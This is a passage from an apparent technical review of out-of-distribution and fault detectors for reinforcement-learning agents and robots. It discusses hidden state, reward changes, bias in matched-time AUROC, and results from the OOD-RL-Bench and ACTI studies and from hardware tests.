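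The comparison method fitted an ensemble of probabilistic models to each environment and used the KL divergence between them as its score. Sontakke and colleagues report that it detected fewer changes or raised many false alarms. Its threshold was an average of KL values from several random seeds, which is low if those values came from unchanged environments, so its poor results may be partly due to the threshold and not the lack of experiments. GalilAI's own rule also has a gap, because as written it flags any new environment that resembles only one training environment. Splitting the two into two clusters always leaves the new one alone.

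The deployed machine cannot do its normal work while the search tries sequences of test actions on it. Trajectories are easiest to compare if every trial starts from the same position, and the training environments must still be available for the same trials. A simulated robot can do front flips at no risk, but an operator would not want a real one to try them to find out whether its motor is weak. Repeating a short, fixed list of safe movements at every start-up avoids the search and keeps much of its benefit, but it covers only the faults that its designers thought of, and none that develop between checks.

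### Hidden state

Unchanged dynamics can look changed if the log omits a variable that affects them. Suppose a robot carries a parcel in half of its episodes, a parcel reduces each movement to 80 per cent of its usual size, and the log does not record parcels. At a command of 0.5, a movement averages 0.4 with a parcel and 0.5 without one. A model fitted to the training record predicts 0.45 and treats the difference between episodes as random noise at each step.

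Every healthy episode now looks abnormal. Over 100 steps, the average movement is close to either 0.4 or 0.5, while the model predicts 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so both kinds of episode lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction. The environment is the same as in training, but the model assumes that the steps of an episode are independent draws when they share a hidden cause.

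Calibrating on whole episodes stops these false alarms, because the held-out record then includes episodes with and without a parcel. But a motor at 80 per cent strength without a parcel averages 0.4, the same as a sound motor with one. The fault becomes visible in the first episode in which the weakened motor carries a parcel, when the average falls to 0.32. If half the episodes have parcels, that takes two episodes on average.

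Writing $u$ for the hidden quantity, the kernel that the log can reveal is

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\; p(u\mid s,a).$$

The last factor depends on the policy and on the conditions of use. If the warehouse starts handling only heavy goods, the left side changes although the physics does not. A change of policy can also alter the left side, even when the log records the actions. Suppose a new policy uses a camera that the log omits, and gives large commands only when it sees a parcel. Every large command in the log then produces a movement of 80 per cent, so a healthy motor looks weak.

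The simplest remedy is to add a sensor for the parcel, if somebody knows that parcels matter. Otherwise the monitor can infer the hidden quantity from a window of past steps, as Zhang and colleagues' network inferred joint health from the last ten. Ten steps of HalfCheetah's 23 numbers make 230 inputs, so comparable data become much scarcer. A model with memory can also mistake a fault for a change in the hidden quantity. If a weak motor causes a few short movements, the model may infer a parcel, predict more short movements, and so fail to detect the fault.

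### A changed goal

The most complete blind spot is the reward, because a frozen agent's transitions stay the same when the goal moves, as in the earlier gridworld. Mittag and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the reward in otherwise identical runs. The transition detectors' scores remained byte-for-byte identical, while the AUROC of a control detector that read the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

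None of the earlier remedies help here. Test actions fail because every action affects the state as it did before, and the simulator matches the log at every step. Observing for longer only adds more of the same data. But if reaching the goal ends an episode and the log records endings, an episode that continues after the agent reaches the old goal is evidence of the change.

Otherwise, somebody has to check the outcomes, though a random sample can be enough. If a delivery robot takes every parcel to the old address and a person checks one delivery in 50 at random, about 49 parcels are misdelivered before a check finds the error. Checking one in ten reduces that to about nine but takes five times as much labour.

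## Controlled comparisons of the detectors

Researchers can compare detectors directly on changes that leave a trace in the log. They introduce a known fault at a known step, run every detector on the same episodes and compute each detector's AUROC. The rankings depend heavily on which faults and which healthy examples the researchers choose.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro built a benchmark for OOD detection in RL in 2021, when they knew of no other. They trained policies for Cartpole, Pendulum and the video game Pong. In Cartpole and Pendulum they changed one quantity at a time, such as gravity or the length of the pole, to between a twentieth and twenty times its usual value. In Pong they added noise or blur to the screen images. They tested the detectors on versions in which the policy failed, so the results do not cover changes that the policy could handle.

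The three detectors all measure the agent's own uncertainty. The ensemble compares several networks, while dropout and DropConnect run one network repeatedly, switching off random units and random connections respectively. The main results list only the best of several trials, which favours unstable methods. With a Cartpole pole four times its usual length, the ensemble's best trial reached 0.993, but its average over five trials was 0.883, practically the same as DropConnect's 0.880. With gravity eight times normal, DropConnect scored from 0.693 to 0.992 across trials. The ensemble did best on blurred Pong images but had no advantage on noisy ones, and dropout did better on Pendulum.

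### Scores that drift during an episode

Later tests usually start the fault partway through an episode and use the steps before it as healthy examples. Under this comparison, the start-up phase in the earlier density example lowered a detector's AUROC, but drift can raise it.

In this invented case, an episode has six steps and a fault begins at step 4. Detector A's score rises during every run and is unaffected by the fault. Detector B's score falls during a healthy run, and the fault adds 2.5 to it.

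| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, healthy run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Detector A, faulty run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Detector B, healthy run | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Detector B, faulty run | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Comparing steps 4 to 6 of the faulty run with steps 1 to 3 gives detector A an AUROC of 1 and detector B 0.33. Matched-time AUROC compares the same faulty steps with steps 4 to 6 of the healthy run, which gives detector A 0.5, counting ties as half, and detector B 1. This reverses the ranking of the detectors, and only the matched-time ranking is right.

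Mittag and colleagues obtain the healthy run by repeating the episode in the simulator with the same random seed. If the fault only changes the recorded readings, the healthy run is the recording before the change. If the fault acts during the run, the two runs are identical until it starts and then diverge, so a detector also gets credit for detecting the fault's consequences, such as a lander that has drifted off course.

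Matching by time removes the bias but not all of the drift. The procedure pools the scores after the onset from each run and computes one AUROC from the two pools, so a faulty score at step 4 is also compared with a healthy score at step 6. If the fault raised each of detector A's scores by 0.5, every faulty score would be higher than its healthy twin, but the AUROC would be only 0.67. Subtracting the healthy average for each time step from a detector's scores can avoid this loss.

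A simpler correction is to pretend that a fault occurred in a healthy run, compute the AUROC, and subtract its excess over 0.5 from the detector's ordinary AUROC. This penalises good detectors, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If drift alone gives a detector an AUROC of 0.67, its corrected score cannot exceed 0.83, even if it separates faulty from healthy steps perfectly. Mittag and colleagues therefore use the correction only as a diagnostic.

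Neither method is easy to apply to a physical robot, because it can't repeat an episode exactly. An engineer would have to compare faulty runs with separate healthy runs on the same timetable.

### Eight detectors on the lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, applies matched-time scoring to one lunar lander policy. It tests nine faults with 20 episodes each, and each fault begins at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps. The table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault. Time-series features are statistics of a recent window of readings, an idea similar to DEXTER's.

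| Fault | Effect after the onset | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 |
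| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine | The craft repeats an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state grows by a constant factor | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | The same factor builds up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The factor applies only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

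PEDM, which scores a transition by its smallest sampled prediction error, had the highest average over the nine faults, 0.874. Time-series features averaged 0.839, kernel density 0.730, ensemble disagreement 0.720, an autoencoder 0.705 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. PEDM's average over the three faults that change the dynamics was lower, at 0.81.

The Lyapunov detector's results show how much drift can inflate a score. The detector measures how quickly the current path separates from the most similar healthy path. Its average AUROC was 0.901 under the within-episode comparison but 0.539, close to chance, with matched-time scoring. It scored 0.812 even on healthy flights with an imaginary fault at step 166. A running-sum detector based on CUSUM averaged 0.495, although it was designed for lasting changes such as these.

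The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may partly come from how the benchmark labels the data. Every step after the onset counts as faulty, but the physics differs only on steps when the main engine fires. A detector that recognised all of those steps and guessed on the rest would get an AUROC of about $0.5 + f/2$, where $f$ is the fraction of steps with the main engine on. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps, the limit would be 0.625, close to PEDM's 0.636. A detector that combines evidence from several steps can exceed this limit, because a high score on one step also raises the scores of neighbouring steps.

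The size of the fault matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Mittag and colleagues varied the factor in the scaled-dynamics fault and recorded PEDM's matched-time AUROC:

| Factor applied to each change of state | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.608 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.882 | 0.927 |

The headline figure for this fault matches the result at a factor of 2.2, where the lander's state changes by more than twice the normal amount at every step. A 15 per cent change, which is probably closer to ordinary wear, was hard to detect.

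A high AUROC did not guarantee early alarms either. PEDM had the longest average delay of the eight detectors, 272 steps out of a possible 334, and its delay for action-conditioned dynamics was the full 334. Its alarm threshold was the highest score in the held-out healthy data, and few faulty scores reached it. On scaled dynamics, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly below PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM.

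Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the framework, since they come from a single policy in a single simulated environment.

### ACTI and fourteen other detectors

The larger study by Mittag and colleagues, from November 2026, covers six simulated environments: the lunar lander, the two-link pendulum Acrobot, the running robot HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, a humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure for each policy. The repetition matters because episodes from one policy reflect the same learned behavior, so treating them as independent would overstate the certainty of the results.

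The study also introduces a detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). It fits two dynamics models to healthy data. The forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reverse model $q_r$ works backwards from the next state and the same action to the state before. The detector computes the contrast

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

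and measures its distance from the healthy average $\mu(t)$ for that time step, in units of the healthy standard deviation $\sigma(t)$:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$. The absolute value of the contrast is necessary because a fault can raise or lower the contrast. In a test on Breakout, the absolute contrast had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.491 for the signed contrast and 0.548 for its negative.

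The contrast subtracts one model's log-likelihood from the other's. This is meant to cancel the difficulty of transitions that are hard to predict in both directions, but in a simple case it also cancels the fault. Suppose a joint moves by its command plus noise of 0.1, and its positions are spread widely. The forward model expects the joint to end up at $s+a$, and the reverse model expects it to have started at $s'-a$. With the motor at 80 per cent strength and a command of 0.5, the joint moves about 0.4. Both models are then wrong by 0.1 and both log-likelihoods fall by 0.5 nats, so the contrast stays at zero, although the forward log-likelihood alone would reveal the fault. In larger machines the two errors differ more, and the contrast keeps some information.

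The table shows averages over the six environments for a selection of the fifteen detectors. The third column gives the share of healthy steps a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. The single forward model predicts the next state without estimating uncertainty.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Healthy steps flagged | Detection delay (steps) | Time per transition (microseconds) |
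|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 15 |

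ACTI's lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of five severity levels, ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827, while at the highest levels their scores were within about 0.02 of each other. PEDM's ensemble of probabilistic networks did barely better than the single forward model, which is about 350 times faster. A robot that takes 50 steps a second has 20,000 microseconds per step. DEXTER would use nearly all of that time at its median speed, and on Breakout it needs 117,000 microseconds.

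Which of the two density detectors scores higher depends on the number of readings. On the lunar lander, with eight readings, kernel density scored 0.816 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.753. On the humanoid, with 45 readings, kernel density scored 0.666 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.959, which fits the earlier calculation of how much data a kernel estimate needs in many dimensions.

The detection delays need careful interpretation because the alarm thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5 per cent of healthy steps. A detector that fired at random on 5 per cent of steps would raise its first alarm after 19 steps on average, so a delay of 11 or 12 steps is only a modest improvement. The threshold was also looser than in OOD-RL-Bench, which helps explain why PEDM's delay was 12.5 steps here and 272 there, although the faults and environments differ too.

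#### What produced ACTI's lead

To test whether the contrast helps, Mittag and colleagues built ACTI-Forward, which keeps the calibration and smoothing but uses only the forward model. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, which was not a statistically significant difference, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. A version with only the reverse model also did about as well as ACTI. The researchers recommend ACTI-Forward and note that without this control they would have credited ACTI's success to the contrast.

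The other parts contributed as follows:

| Part of the detector | Gain in AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 20 scores instead of using one | 0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Calibrating each time step separately | 0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Giving the models the action | 0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |

ACTI led PEDM by 0.041 overall, about the same as the gain from averaging, though that gain comes from the middle severity level only. PEDM scored single transitions, so averaging its scores over 20 steps might close much of the gap, but the study did not test this. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that ACTI's models are better than PEDM's.

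The gain from using actions is small because, as noted earlier, these policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

Healthy episodes with an imaginary fault again produced false results. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM, Mahalanobis distance and ACTI itself, showed a statistically significant difference between steps "after the fault" and earlier ones. The single forward model and DEXTER did not. To check that matched-time scoring preserves real evidence, Mittag and colleagues randomly swapped the healthy and faulty labels in blocks of 25 steps, 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped labels.

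#### Three of the four faults are edited recordings

Before running any detector, the researchers checked whether each fault could be adjusted to five clearly different strengths in each environment, which prevents them from choosing a strength that suits a particular detector. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and a stuck actuator passed in all six environments, and the main ranking uses only these four faults. The researchers had planned to require at least six such faults, but lowered the minimum to four when they saw which ones qualified.

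Sensor noise, sensor dropout and regime switch all corrupt the recorded readings of a healthy run. They make up three quarters of the headline average, yet none of them is OOD under the 2023 definition of Haider and colleagues. The researchers edited the readings after the run, so the policy never received the corrupted values, whereas a real faulty sensor would mislead the policy and change the robot's path. Only the stuck actuator affects the robot's behavior, and it alters the executed action while leaving the physics unchanged.

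The ranking excludes the results for changed dynamics, which are analyzed separately. The table covers six of the eight qualifying combinations.

| Environment and change | ACTI | PEDM | Time-series features | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, scaled dynamics | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lunar lander, gradual drift | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
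| Acrobot, scaled dynamics | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Acrobot, action-conditioned | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Breakout, action-conditioned | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In the other two combinations, PEDM scored 0.89 on gradual drift in Acrobot and 0.73 on scaled dynamics in Breakout. Time-series features scored 0.92 on the same Breakout test.

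On the lander and Acrobot, ACTI and PEDM score within about 0.02 of each other and well above the state densities, which are close to chance. This agrees with the earlier argument that a density can miss a change in dynamics when the states stay familiar. On Breakout, however, the densities do reasonably well on two of the changes, and PEDM does worse than time-series features on drift. The detectors receive Breakout's screen as 128 random combinations of pixels, so its results may be weak evidence about physical machines.

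Action-conditioned dynamics should be the best test of whether a detector benefits from knowing the action. Knowing it gave ACTI no clear benefit in Acrobot, where it scored 0.630 with actions and 0.622 without, or in Breakout, where it scored 0.894 with actions and 0.897 without.

HalfCheetah, Ant and the humanoid are missing from the table because none of the three changes in dynamics qualified in those environments. In several cases, a strong fault made the simulation numerically unstable. The study therefore gives no results for altered physics on legged robots, where a weak motor or a slippery floor matters especially.

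Rankings also differ between studies of the same disturbances. In the 2023 tests, PEDM averaged 0.85 on the severe disturbances of Pusher, an arm that pushes an object. In the results of Aljaafari and colleagues, PEDM scored 0.50 on Pusher under both minor and severe action scaling, while DEXTER scored 0.84 under minor scaling and 0.76 under severe scaling. They used steps before the fault as healthy examples, so drift may have affected their scores. Haider and colleagues did the same, so this can't explain why PEDM did so much worse than in 2023. The two groups may have implemented PEDM or trained their policies differently.

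### Real robots and natural faults

All six environments in the ACTI study are simulations. The healthy test runs come from the same simulator as the training data, whereas a real robot would differ from its simulator even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues add that their tests leave out hardware wear and combinations of faults, and that every fault starts at a preset step. Three tests on hardware address some of these limits, though each uses a different kind of monitor.

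Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, trained a monitor in simulation and ran it at 50 steps a second on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The monitor is a recurrent network that learns healthy motion and computes a separate negative log-likelihood for each reading. It raises an alarm if any one reading, or the average of all readings, is too unlikely. On the real robot it caught 89 per cent of 63 abnormal runs, which included pushes, collisions, extra loads, delayed signals and motor failures.

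The researchers set the thresholds from three one-minute healthy runs on the real robot, so a constant difference between the robot and the simulator does not trigger an alarm. An alarm means that the robot has departed from its recent healthy behaviour. To find out how far the robot differs from its training environment, an engineer has to set the thresholds from simulated data instead, which RAPT also allows.

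Only 15 of the 78 runs were healthy, so even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as 18 per cent. The simulated tests are stricter, with thresholds that allow false alarms in only 0.5 per cent of healthy episodes. At those thresholds, RAPT caught between 67 and 75 per cent of faults, depending on the task, and the best competing detector caught between 30 and 44 per cent. Using the largest reading's score instead of the average improved the results most, which suggests that faults often appear in only a few readings. The tests didn't include PEDM or DEXTER, so they don't show how RAPT compares with the detectors in the earlier tables.

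*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tests a monitor on a free-flying robot built for space research, which steers towards a target using a camera. When the researchers changed the surroundings, their monitor raised an alarm after 18 steps on average, compared with 58 for an existing method. Neither method raised an alarm when nothing had changed. Because the monitor works on camera images, the result is only weak evidence of how well it would detect changed dynamics from joint readings.

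The least encouraging result comes from *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026), which moved a monitor that estimates a robot arm's progress through its task unchanged from simulation to a real Franka arm. The monitor raises an alarm if progress is too low by a mid-task deadline. Over 45 trials, its AUROC was 0.625 for known objects and 0.672 for new ones, and the researchers treat neither as distinguishable from chance. It caught half of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 26 per cent. The monitor had looked nearly perfect when they scored it on the objects used to fit it.

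The Franka arm's failures seem to have come from the policy itself, whereas Munn and colleagues and the free-flyer researchers staged their faults. This is weak evidence that natural failures are harder to detect than staged ones, because it comes from 45 trials and a different kind of monitor. None of these studies followed a machine until a part wore out on its own, so none measured how early a detector would notice slow wear on real hardware.
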